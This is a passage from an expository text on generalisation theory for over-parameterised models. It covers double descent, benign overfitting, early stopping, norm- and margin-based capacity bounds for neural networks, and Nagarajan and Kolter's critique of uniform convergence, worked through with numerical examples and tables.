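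But if the squared coefficients fall off as 1/j² and the learner adds features in order of importance, 14 features give a test loss of about 0.12. The large model had an advantage in the first case because the learner didn't know which features mattered.

Hastie and colleagues also describe a case where the test loss keeps falling as p grows beyond n. In this case, each feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables, so adding features gives the learner a better estimate of those variables. They argue that this resembles neural networks more closely than independent features do. The linear analysis is also relevant to very wide networks whose weights hardly change during training, because these behave like linear models with a very large number of fixed features.

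The connection has limits. Montanari shows that a very wide network of this kind can fail to learn a single neuron even with enough examples for training one neuron to succeed. With far fewer than d² examples, for example, the wide network can learn only the linear part of the neuron's output.

Classical degrees of freedom cannot describe the second descent, because they equal n for every method that fits the training data exactly. Patil and colleagues propose a different count: the number of parameters at which ordinary least squares would have the same gap on new inputs as the method being measured. If both methods train on 1,000 samples of pure noise, the count for the minimum-norm solution is about 910 with 1,100 parameters, 585 with 2,000 and 411 with 10,000. By this measure, the minimum-norm solution with 10,000 parameters overfits noise less than ordinary least squares with 500.

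### Benign overfitting

A model that fits noisy data exactly can predict well only if it learns the signal and stores the noise where it does little harm. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler called this benign overfitting in 2020 and found conditions for it in linear regression that depend on how the variance of the inputs is distributed over directions.

Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix). The effective rank of the directions after the first k is

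r(k) = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)² / (vₖ₊₁² + vₖ₊₂² + …).

If m of these variances are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is m. If one of them is much larger than all the others together, it is close to 1. In the version that Montanari presents, the excess risk due to noise is at most of order

σ²(k/n + n/r(k)),

for a k that depends on the variances and on n. The first k directions behave like an ordinary regression with k parameters. The others absorb the rest of the noise, which is harmless if their effective rank is much larger than n.

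Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 directions with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001, and that the signal lies in the first 10. Ignoring constants, the excess risk from noise is σ²(10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000), or 0.02σ². Each weak direction helps fit the noise with only a tiny coefficient. On a new input, these contributions nearly cancel because the values in the weak directions are unrelated to those in the training data. The strong directions vary enough for the model to recover about 99% of each true coefficient.

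With σ² = 1, the test loss is about 1.02 and the training loss is 0, so the gap is about 1.02, while √(p/n) is about 10. As with classifiers that fit noisy labels exactly, only the excess risk is small.

Many weak directions do not make overfitting benign if the signal lies in them too. With equal variances, the noise term falls as p grows, but the model also loses the signal, as the table showed. The variances must also decrease slowly enough. Overfitting is benign when the variance of the i-th direction falls only a little faster than 1/i. In Montanari's simulations with infinitely many features, variances that fell faster, as a power of i such as 1/i², left a noise term that did not shrink with n, and he recommends an explicit penalty on large coefficients in that case.

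### Early stopping

Stopping training before the model fits all the noise can also reduce the gap. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculate how a linear model's training and test losses change during gradient descent. The training loss always falls, but the test loss can reach a minimum and then rise.

The explanation is that gradient descent learns quickly in directions where the inputs vary a lot and slowly where they vary little. Suppose the true coefficient in some direction is b, and let v be the sum of the squared training inputs in that direction. If training starts from zero, the squared error of the coefficient after time t is on average

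b²e^(−2vt) + (σ²/v)(1 − e^(−vt))².

The first term is the error from signal not yet learned, and the second is the error from noise already fitted. With b² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, training forever gives an error of 0.2 in a direction with v = 1, but 20 in a direction with v = 0.01. If training stops at t = 1.8, the errors are 0.17 and 0.97. Stopping then leaves most of the signal in the weak direction unlearned, but avoids nearly all the error from noise there.

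Advani and colleagues compare early stopping with ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of squared coefficients. If the inputs, noise and true coefficients are all normally distributed, no method has a lower average test loss than ridge regression with the best penalty. In an example where the signal is five times as strong as the noise, early stopping comes within 3% of this optimum. The difference is largest near p = n.

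With the best ridge penalty, the gaps in the earlier table would be about 0.19, 0.71, 0.96, 1.22 and 1.44. The peak disappears, and the gap keeps rising with p, but more and more slowly. The peak therefore comes from fitting the training data as closely as possible, not from the number of parameters alone.

Early stopping works well only if the initial weights are small. When p exceeds n, the training inputs do not vary in p − n directions, so training never changes the weights in those directions. If their random starting values are large, they add an error that training cannot remove.

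The same paper tests these ideas on two-layer ReLU networks with a random first layer, in which gradient descent trains only the output weights. The 300 training examples came from a noisy teacher network with 30 hidden units. Long training did the most harm to networks with about 300 hidden units. With early stopping, the largest network, which had more than 16,000 hidden units, had the lowest test loss, but without it the best size was about 60 units.

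Dar and colleagues note that large language models are often trained with only one or a few passes over their text and need not fit it exactly. Formulas that assume an exact fit therefore do not directly describe these models' generalisation gap.

### Fewer effective parameters

Akaike's criterion counts every parameter, which is appropriate when each one changes the predictions in its own way. But suppose a model predicts a·b·x and the true relation is y = 0 plus noise. Any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct, so the correct settings form two crossing lines instead of a single point. Neural networks have many such redundancies. For example, if a hidden unit's output weight is zero, its input weights have no effect.

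Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces p with a quantity that takes this into account, the learning coefficient λ. As η shrinks, the volume of parameter settings whose expected loss is within η of the minimum falls like η^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. For a model with p parameters and a single correct setting, λ is normally p/2. For the model a·b·x it is 1/2, so the two parameters count as one.

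The theorems apply to Bayesian learners, which average their predictions over all parameter settings, weighted by how probable each setting is given the data. For large n, such a learner's expected log loss on new data exceeds the minimum by about λ/n, compared with p/(2n) for an ordinary model. The effective number of parameters is therefore 2λ, which is never more than p and can be much smaller. The gap itself is about 2ν/n, where ν, the singular fluctuation, also equals p/2 for ordinary models. The excess loss and the gap are both still proportional to 1/n. It is an open question how well these results describe a network trained by gradient descent to a single setting of its weights.

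## Can the size of the weights replace their number?

With 1,000 examples, the minimum-norm solution with 10,000 parameters overfitted noise less than ordinary least squares with 500. This suggests measuring a model's capacity by the size of its weights instead of their number. Linear functions have a simple bound of this kind. Extending it to deep networks is much harder, because the norms themselves tend to depend on the number of units or layers.

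### Linear functions with small weights

Take all functions w·x whose weight vector w has length at most B, on inputs of length at most R. The correlation of such a function with random signs is w·s/n, where

s = σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ.

The best w points in the direction of s and has the full length B, so the highest correlation is B‖s‖/n. The vector s is the end point of a random walk with n steps, each of length at most R. In the average of ‖s‖², the products of different steps cancel, because σᵢσⱼ is +1 as often as −1. Only the squared lengths of the steps remain, and they add up to at most nR². The average length of s is therefore at most R√n, and

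Rademacher complexity ≤ BR/√n.

This bound does not depend on the number of parameters. With B = 10, R = 1 and 10,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.1, whether there are a hundred weights or a billion. According to UBC's slides, some kernel machines have an infinite VC dimension, yet learning still works if the predictor has a small norm.

The norm also depends on the labels, as any measure that explains the random-label experiments must. A linear function that fits n coin tosses exactly has a correlation of 1 with them, so its norm must be at least n/‖s‖, which is typically √n/R or more. For 10,000 inputs of length 1, √n/R is 100, and a norm of 100 gives a complexity bound of 1. If the labels follow a clear pattern, a much smaller norm may be enough to fit them.

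*Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) treats the linear bound as a model for what a theory of networks should achieve.

### How the parameter count returns

The norm bound is √(B²R²/n), so B²R² replaces p in the parameter-counting rule, √(p/n). The norm bound is smaller only if B²R² is less than p. If every weight is +1 or −1, then B² equals p, and for inputs of length 1 the two formulas give the same value.

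The number of weights can also matter through the length of the inputs. If the p coordinates of x are independent standard normal variables, the typical squared length of an input is p. Limiting the weights to B = 1 then gives √(p/n) again. The functions allowed by this limit are the same class as in the earlier derivation in p dimensions, those with a mean square of at most 1.

The norm bound does much better when most coordinates vary little. The benign overfitting example had 10 directions with variance 1 and 100,000 with variance 0.0001, so the mean squared length of an input was only 20. With B = 1 and 1,000 examples, the complexity is at most 0.14, while √(p/n) is 10. But the function that fitted the noise exactly had a norm of about 10, which raises the bound to 1.4, and its gap did not shrink either.

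A norm also depends on how the model is written. UBC's slides give an example in which polynomials of degree 1,000 exactly fit noisy points from a cubic curve. One solution minimises the norm of the coefficients in the Legendre basis, a set of polynomials uncorrelated on the interval from −1 to 1. It has a norm of about 2 and predicts reasonably well. Another minimises the norm of the ordinary coefficients of x, x², x³ and so on. It predicts terribly, and its norm in the Legendre basis is about 700,000. A small norm therefore means little unless the model is written in a suitable set of features.

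### Norms and margins

Doubling w doubles its norm but doesn't change the predictions of a classifier that uses only the sign of w·x. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) concludes that a norm-based bound on the error rate must take the scale of the outputs into account. A bound can do this by using the margin, which is y(w·x) for an example with label y = ±1. The margin is positive if the prediction is right, and it doubles when w doubles.

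Combining the norm bound with the margin loss gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2BR/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The bound depends on γ and B only through the ratio γ/B, which is a distance from the decision boundary when the weight vector has length B. Suppose that 98% of 10,000 training inputs of length 1 are on the correct side of the boundary and at least 0.1 from it. With δ = 0.05, the test error is at most 0.02 + 0.2 + 0.012, or about 0.23. If the minimum distance is only 0.01, the middle term is 2 and the bound is vacuous, since the test error can't exceed 1.

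Comparing margins without norms is just as misleading. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that a bound would be invalid if it didn't normalise margins by the norms of the weights, since scaling up the weights can make every margin as large as we like without changing any prediction.

The bound assumes that B and γ are fixed in advance, but nobody knows the norm or the margins until training is over. We can therefore apply the bound separately for B/γ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, allowing the k-th version a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to δ, so all the versions hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and we can use the one that fits the trained model. This increases the bound only slightly. For B/γ = 100 and 10,000 examples, the last term rises from 0.012 to 0.025.

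*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves one bound based on the number of parameters and another based on the size of the weights, both for the same task. A two-layer network receives a list of numbers from 0 to q − 1 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by q. With m hidden units and n training examples, the parameter-counting bound is of order √(mq/n). If the hidden units compute sines, some solutions have large margins relative to their norms, and the norm bound for these solutions is of order q/√n at any width. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this is smaller than the parameter-counting bound once m exceeds q. The norm bound is much weaker with ReLU units, because it is useful only if training can find a solution with small weights and large margins, and the best known exact ReLU solutions have normalised margins that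 shrink exponentially with the length of the list.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, extended the idea to networks. An earlier conference version, Bartlett's *For valid generalization*, considers sigmoid networks with L layers in which the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most A. For d inputs of limited size, the test error exceeds the share of training examples with small margins by at most the order of

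(cA)^(L(L+1)/2) × √(ln d/n),

where c is a constant and we leave out further logarithms. The number of units does not appear. As Telgarsky remarks, the result drew attention to networks with the same architecture, and so the same VC dimension, but different norms and different gaps.

The proof replaces the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension. This is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way while keeping each output at least γ from a threshold fixed for that point. Training with squared error suits such a bound because a low error means that most outputs are on the correct side of zero and well away from it. If the labels are ±1 and the mean squared error is 0.04, at most 16% of the outputs can be on the wrong side or within 0.5 of zero. Bartlett saw the result as support for weight decay and early stopping, which both keep weights small.

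This bound worsens sharply with depth, as the exponent is 3 with two layers and 15 with five. It can also depend on width through A. If a unit has m inputs with random weights of typical size 1/√m, their absolute values add up to about 0.8√m.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks under a range of norms. The most familiar is the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared weights in a layer. For inputs of length at most R, their bound is

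Rademacher complexity ≤ 2^(L−1) × ‖W₁‖_F × … × ‖W_L‖_F × R/√n.

The proof removes one layer at a time, starting at the output. If the hidden layers are fixed, the output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so the best output weights point towards the signed sum of that layer's outputs, just as w pointed towards s. This replaces the output layer with a factor of ‖W_L‖_F.

The remaining problem is to make the signed sum of hidden outputs as long as possible. A ReLU unit's output doubles when its weights double, so each unit contributes to the squared length of the sum in proportion to its squared weights. The Frobenius norm limits the total of these squares. The sum is therefore longest when the unit that matches the signs most closely has all the weight and the others have none. Adding more units cannot make the sum longer, so the bound does not depend on the width.

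The contraction lemma now removes the ReLU from this unit. This introduces a factor of 2 here, because the sum can be large in either direction. The same problem remains for a network with one fewer layer. After the last step only the inputs remain, and their signed sum has an average length of at most R√n.

The choice of norm matters for the second step. If we limit the length of each unit's weight vector instead of the total for the layer, the bound gains a factor of √m for each hidden layer of m units, or about 32 for 1,000 units. Neyshabur and colleagues show that some such factor is unavoidable. We can replace a unit with m identical copies and let the next layer average them. The function stays the same, but the averaging unit has m weights of 1/m, so its weight vector has length only 1/√m. Repeating this at many layers makes the product of the norms as small as we like.

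Golowich and colleagues found a way to avoid most of the factor 2^(L−1). Let Z be the largest signed sum for a given pattern of signs. For any positive number λ, the average of Z is at most

(1/λ) × ln(average of e^(λZ)).

The proof peels off the layers inside the exponential. Each step still multiplies the average by 2, but taking the logarithm turns the product 2^L into a sum, L·ln 2. With the best λ, the factor 2^(L−1) becomes √(2L·ln 2) + 1, which for ten layers is about 4.7 instead of 512.

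Even a factor of √L can overstate the effect of depth. A ReLU network with one unit per layer computes the same functions as a single ReLU unit, however deep it is. Golowich and colleagues therefore also prove a bound with no explicit dependence on depth, but it shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Ignoring logarithms, it is smaller than the √L bound only if L exceeds √n, which means more than 100 layers with 10,000 examples. It also requires the product of the layers' norms to stay bounded. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, the product is 2^L and the bound again grows exponentially with depth.

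### Spectral norms

The Frobenius norm of a wide layer is usually large. A matrix with 1,000 rows and columns and random weights of standard deviation 1/√1,000 has a Frobenius norm of about 32. Its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is only about 2 and hardly changes with the width.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, base their bound on the product of the spectral norms, which limits how fast the network's output can change with its input. Let sⱼ be the spectral norm of layer j. Let tⱼ be the sum, over the units in the layer, of the distance between each unit's weight vector and a reference vector chosen in advance. Apart from logarithms, the test error of a ReLU network exceeds the share of training examples with margin below γ by at most the order of

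(R/(γ√n)) × s₁s₂…s_L × [(t₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (t_L/s_L)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

The proof approximates each weight matrix by a member of a finite set, instead of peeling. Each later layer multiplies the resulting error by at most its spectral norm. The factor in square brackets comes from the number of matrices needed for a good approximation.

This factor implicitly depends on both width and depth. If the reference vectors are zero, each tⱼ is at least sⱼ, so the factor is at least L^(3/2). Golowich and colleagues point out that the bound is then trivial once L reaches about n^(1/3), even if the product of the spectral norms is 1. With 50,000 examples, that happens at 37 layers. In wide layers, tⱼ is usually far larger than sⱼ because tⱼ sums the lengths of all the units' weight vectors.

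The following table shows how much these bounds still depend on the size of the network. It gives the factor that multiplies 1/√n in each bound for a network with 1,000 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output, whose weights are random with standard deviation 1/√1,000. The factors assume R = γ = 1 and omit constants and logarithms that the bounds leave unspecified. The last column shows what happens to each factor if the number of inputs and the width of every hidden layer double.

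| Bound | Factor | Effect of doubling the width |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count, √p | 1,700 | × 2 |
| Bartlett (for sigmoid units) | about 10¹⁴ | × 32 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 250,000 | × 2.8 |
| Golowich and colleagues | 110,000 | × 2.8 |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, zero reference | 21,000 | × 2 |

All four norm bounds are worse than the bound from counting parameters. None of their formulas contains the width explicitly, except possibly in logarithms, but the norms grow with the width for ordinary random weights.

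A better proof based on spectral norms alone cannot remove the width either. Golowich and colleagues show that if only the spectral norms are bounded, the Rademacher complexity can be as large as √m times their product, multiplied by R/√n. They also prove that bounds based on Frobenius norms must generally depend on the product of those norms.

The spectral bound ranks networks better than it predicts the size of their gaps. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The product of spectral norms correlated closely with the gap (which they call excess risk), but kept growing after the gap levelled off. Dividing by the margins removed this growth. The raw margins were similar for true and random labels, but the margins divided by the norms were clearly smaller for random labels. By this measure, CIFAR-100 with its true labels looked just as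 hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, and weight decay made no visible difference.

### Distance from the starting point

Much of a trained network's norm comes from its random initial weights. The spectral bound can leave out their contribution by using them as the reference vectors, which is allowed because they are fixed before training uses any examples. In the network from the table, if training moves each unit's weight vector by 0.01 and barely changes the spectral norms, this choice reduces the factor from 21,000 to about 210.

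For linear functions, measuring the weights from their starting point w⁰ does not change the bound. Every function in the class is w⁰·x plus a linear function with weights of length at most B. The term w⁰·x is the same for all of them, so its correlation with random signs averages to zero, and the complexity is still at most BR/√n.

*Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that training by stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of examples) keeps the distance from initialisation independent of the width. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) finds that in two-layer networks, each hidden unit moves less as the width grows. In small networks a trained unit's weights are almost perpendicular to their initial values, but in large ones they point in almost the same direction. In the output layer,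 the norm and the distance from initialisation are nearly equal, so using the distance instead of the norm gains little there.

The proof is harder for networks than for linear functions because the initial weights do not contribute a fixed function that we can subtract. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) obtains a bound that does not depend on the size of the network, but the bound requires a smooth activation function, so it does not cover ReLU.

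### The path norm of the distance moved

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, prove a bound for two-layer networks with any activation function of limited slope, including ReLU. Suppose there are m hidden units and one output. Unit j has the weight vector wⱼ, which started at wⱼ⁰, and the output weight vⱼ. The path norm of the distance from initialisation is

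κ = |v₁|·‖w₁ − w₁⁰‖ + … + |vₘ|·‖wₘ − wₘ⁰‖.

A unit that has moved a long way adds little to κ if its output weight is small. Suppose all output weights are 1/√m and only one unit has moved, by a distance of 1. Then κ is 1/√m, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. The product of Frobenius norms, ‖W − W⁰‖_F × ‖v‖, is never smaller than κ, and in this example it is 1.

For inputs of length 1 and a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every such network has a gap of at most the order of

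(‖v‖·a + κ)/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

apart from logarithms. Here a² is the sum of the squared outputs of the hidden units at initialisation, averaged over the training inputs. The term ‖v‖·a is the price of choosing the output weights, and κ is the price of moving the hidden ones.

The usual peeling argument does not work here because it relies on a ReLU unit's output doubling when its weights double, but doubling the distance a unit has moved does not double the change in its output. Lei and Xie therefore sort the units into groups by how far they have moved, from r to 2r, from 2r to 4r, and so on. The distances within a group differ by at most a factor of 2, so dividing each unit's change in output by the distance it has moved loosens the bound by at most that factor. Contraction then limits the complexity of each group. The number of groups is small, and covering all groups and units at once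 adds only a factor of about √ln m. Units that have hardly moved need a separate estimate.

They also prove a lower bound for ReLU networks. Suppose that ‖W − W⁰‖_F is at most B_W and ‖v‖ is at most B_V, and let r₀ be the length of the shortest initial weight vector. If B_W is at least r₀, the Rademacher complexity of the class is at least

B_V × [(B_W − r₀)/5.7 + a/2.8]/√n.

The first part of the lower bound comes from switching off all hidden units except one and using the whole allowance on that unit. Its weight vector can then be any vector of length up to B_W − r₀, so the class is at least half as complex as a class of linear functions. The second part comes from leaving the hidden units where they started and varying only the output weights, which is also a linear problem. The upper bound for the same class matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor when B_W is well above r₀,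 so no proof that uses only these two limits can do much better in that case.

Lei and Xie list ten bounds for two-layer networks with d inputs. The table shows six of them for input vectors of length 1, omitting the factor of 1/√n that multiplies each bound. The last column assumes that ‖v‖, ‖W − W⁰‖_F and the length of each initial weight vector do not change with the width, and that the weights and their movements are spread evenly over the units.

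| Source | Main terms | Growth with width |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues | √(dm) | √m |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | sum of \|vⱼ\|·‖wⱼ‖ | √m |
| Golowich and colleagues | ‖W‖_F·‖v‖ | √m |
| Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | ‖v‖ × sum of ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖, plus a term for the output layer | √m |
| *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* | (‖W⁰‖ + ‖W − W⁰‖_F)·‖v‖ + √m, with the spectral norm of W⁰ | √m |
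| Lei and Xie | κ + ‖v‖·a | logarithmic for κ |

κ multiplies each unit's movement by that unit's own output weight, whereas the spectral bound uses the length of the whole vector v. If the output weights are all of similar size, this makes the term smaller by a factor of √m, which is 512 for the widest network in the experiments.

Lei and Xie write that the contribution of the initial hidden weights, which enter through the term ‖v‖·a, does not increase with m under Kaiming initialisation, the scheme they use. That would be true if the variance of these weights shrank like 1/m. In the usual version of the scheme, the variance is 2/d, so a is about √(m/d) and grows with m.

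### A bound below 1 with 268 million parameters

Lei and Xie computed the bounds, including all constants, for ReLU networks on two simple tasks. One was telling the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart in MNIST, with n = 13,007 training images, and the other was telling aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 10,000. Each image had 1,024 inputs and was scaled to length 1. The networks had from 2⁶ to 2¹⁸ hidden units on MNIST and up to 2¹⁷ on CIFAR-10, with five random starts at each width.

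The path norm of the distance moved was much smaller than the ordinary path norm and hardly changed with width. Of the computed bounds on the gap, only the new one stayed below 1 for every network. The widest MNIST network had about 268 million parameters, more than 20,000 for each training image. For that network, √(dm/n) is about 144.

This is a real improvement, but a bound below 1 can still be weak for a two-way task, where guessing is wrong half the time. We must also add the training loss to the bound, and the margin loss used here penalises even correct answers if their outputs are smaller than 1. A network can therefore make few training errors and have a bound on the gap below 1, but still have no useful guarantee.

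Lei and Xie do not report the actual gaps, so their results do not show how loose the bound is. With 13,007 examples and δ = 0.05, its constants alone keep it from falling below about 0.12, even if the hidden weights never move and the output weights are zero. It therefore could not guarantee a gap anywhere near as small as one percentage point on this task.

Training was also brief and used a small learning rate of 0.001. It stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. These choices favour a bound based on how far the weights move, and the results do not show what would happen if the networks trained until they fitted every example with a large margin. The theorem covers only fully connected networks with one hidden layer, and Lei and Xie leave deeper and convolutional networks as open problems.

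## Why do these bounds fail on trained deep networks?

Lei and Xie's norm-based bound stayed below 1 as their networks grew wider, but they did not vary the number of training examples. Nagarajan and Kolter varied it in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) and found that norm-based bounds can rise as the training set grows, even while the test error falls. They trace the problem to uniform convergence, which nearly all of these bounds rely on.

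### More data, larger bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They used stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 1, meaning that each update used a single example. Training stopped once 99% of the training pictures had a margin of at least 10, where the margin is the output for the right digit minus the largest output for any other digit. As n grew, they measured the following rates:

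| Quantity | Growth with n |
|---|---|
| Test error | n^(−0.43) |
| Distance of the weights from initialisation | at least n^0.4 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | about n |
| Norm-based bounds on the gap | at least n^0.68 |

Ten times as much data cut the test error by about 63% but made the bounds nearly five times as large. The bounds in the last row are the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a similar one by Neyshabur and others.

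The first rows roughly account for the last one. Both bounds multiply the product of the spectral norms by the distance from initialisation relative to those norms, then divide by √n. The product grows roughly like n, so if the five layers shared that growth equally, each spectral norm would grow like n^0.2. The relative distance would also grow like n^0.2, and the bounds would grow like n^(1 + 0.2 − 0.5), or n^0.7. For a network of fixed size, √(p/n) shrinks like n^(−0.5). Its value is far too large, but it falls at nearly the right rate as data is added.

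The rates depend on how the network is trained:

| Training set-up | Test error | Norm-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original, batch size 1 | n^(−0.43) | n^0.68 |
| Batch size 32 | n^(−0.44) | n^(−0.23) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.07) |

The bounds do not always move in the wrong direction as n grows. With batches of 32 they fall, though only about half as fast as the test error on a logarithmic scale. Changing the batch size causes a similar problem when n is fixed. With 16,384 examples, smaller batches lowered the test error slightly but raised the bounds by a factor of about 100. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the noise in small-batch updates moves the weights further without harming the predictions.

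Measuring the weights from a different reference point does not help. When two networks started from the same weights and trained on independent samples, the distance between them also grew with n. It grew even when the two networks trained on the same examples in a different order. Yet every network on the straight line between two solutions from independent samples had about the same test error as those two solutions. Much of the distance that the bounds penalise seems to make no difference to performance on new data.

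### Flipping the noise

The bounds might fail only because large norms are a poor way to describe the functions that training finds. To rule this out, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear problem in which uniform convergence fails even for the smallest class of functions that could be useful.

Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal coordinates are 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent normal variables with variance 32/D, so their squares add up to about 32. The learner is the averaging rule, which multiplies each training input by its label and adds up the results.

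The signal adds up over the examples and contributes 4 to y(w·x) for every input. A training input also contains the same noise that it added to w, which contributes another 32. On a new input, the noise terms nearly cancel. With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000:

| Data | Signal part of y(w·x) | Noise part | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 4 | about 32 | 0 |
| New examples | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 0.00004 |
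| Training set with the noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | 1 |

In the last row, each training example keeps its signal and label but has its noise coordinates multiplied by −1. The classifier gets all of these examples wrong, although it is almost perfect on new data.

The usual bounds are useless here. The parameter-count term √(p/n) is about 32. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length 5.7 and the training margins are about 36, so the norm term 2BR/(γ√n) is about 1.9. The norm term doesn't shrink as n grows if D grows in proportion.

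### Why no smaller class helps

A uniform convergence bound may fail on some training sets, as long as their total probability is at most δ. On all the others, it must hold for every function in the class. For the bound to apply to the functions that the learner produces from these other training sets, the class must contain them. Nagarajan and Kolter take the smallest such class, which contains only those functions. In their example, we can ensure that every function in this class has a tiny test error.

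But the normal distribution is symmetric, so a training set and a copy with its noise reversed are equally likely. If δ is at most 1/4, the chance that either one is among the excluded sets is at most 1/2. So there is a pair in which neither set is excluded, and the classifier trained on one has almost no test error but misclassifies every example in the other. The bound must be at least as large as the difference between that classifier's test error and its error on the second set, which is almost 1.

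For any small ε, they prove that if D is large enough compared with n, the real gap is at most ε while the best two-sided uniform convergence bound (one that limits the difference in both directions) is at least 1 − ε. Giving each function its own bound, as norm-based bounds do, does not avoid the problem, because the excluded training sets have to be the same for all functions, whereas each function has its own bad set.

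If we set the noise weights to zero, the classifier has only a few parameters and a good bound, but that bound does not apply to the original classifier.

### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the same effect in a ReLU network. The inputs had 1,000 coordinates, none of which was pure noise. One class was distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. They trained two-layer networks with 100,000 hidden units on about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, again until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10.

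The test error fell roughly like n^(−0.5). To build the bad set, the researchers projected each training point onto the other sphere and switched its label. The trained network misclassified every point in this set, even when there were 60,000. Because the distributions are uniform, this set is as likely to be drawn as the original, so the argument from the linear example applies again.

Plots of the decision boundary show how this happens. Near a training point, the boundary bulges so far that the nearest point on the other sphere falls on the wrong side. Near new points, the boundary usually lies between the spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations around the training data, which is close to Isola's idea of a simple function plus spikes.

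This experiment uses a real network but artificial data, so the paper does not show that such bad sets exist for photographs. It also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

### The failure is in the harmless direction

The classifiers in these examples do badly on a particular sample but well on new data. Users worry about the opposite case, a model that does well on the training data but badly on new data. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out that a guarantee of good performance only needs to show that bad models rarely do well on the training data. On their reading, the examples rule out using uniform convergence to prove that a model is poor, whereas the aim is to prove that it is good.

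A one-sided bound limits only how far the test loss exceeds the training loss. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) note in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that such a bound always exists when the learner works. If we exclude the training sets that lead to a bad function, every function left in the class has a low test loss. But this argument assumes that the learner works, which the bound was supposed to prove.

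Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds. They argue that it still applies to existing bounds because the proofs of those bounds control both directions at once. This includes PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern randomised models and which researchers usually state in one direction. A new kind of proof that controls only one direction could still avoid the theorem.

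### Bounding a substitute

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the trained model, which they call a surrogate. Writing h for the trained model and q for the surrogate, we have

gap of h = (test loss of h − test loss of q) + gap of q + (training loss of q − training loss of h).

This identity holds for any q. The aim is to find a surrogate with a small gap that uniform convergence can explain, and to bound the other two terms another way.

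In over-parameterised linear regression, the surrogate is the minimum-norm solution for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. In the earlier example of benign overfitting, with a noise variance of 1, the gap was about 1.02. The third term accounts for about 1 of this, because the trained model fits the noise and the surrogate does not. The first term, the extra error on new inputs from fitting the noise, is about 0.02, so the surrogate's own gap is close to zero.

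Negrea and colleagues prove that the surrogate's gap vanishes when the input variances satisfy the known conditions for benign overfitting. However, their bound on the first term comes from the earlier analysis of benign overfitting, which handled the difficult part without uniform convergence. Nobody can train this surrogate in practice, since that would require labels without noise.

Their second example is closer to Nagarajan and Kolter's. Each input is a string of 40 binary digits, and the label depends on whether more than half of them are 1. The learner is wrong only on inputs made by reversing every digit of a training input (unless these are also in the training set). With 1,000 training examples, its test error is below one in a billion, but it gets nearly everything wrong when tested on a copy of the training set with every digit and label reversed.

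The surrogate replaces the first k digits of each training input with random digits and averages over the replacements. It then rarely hits the exact opposite of a training input. With k = 20, the resulting bound on the original learner's gap is about 0.007.

The choice of what to forget matters, because the method becomes circular at both extremes. If the surrogate forgets nothing, it is the original model. If it forgets all the data, it is an average over all possible training sets, and the identity only restates the gap. Negrea and colleagues offer a general recipe of partial forgetting, which keeps some of the information in the training data, redraws the rest at random and averages over the resulting models. The recipe does not specify what to keep, so for a deep network somebody would still have to find a useful choice between the extremes.

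### Counting only the functions that fit

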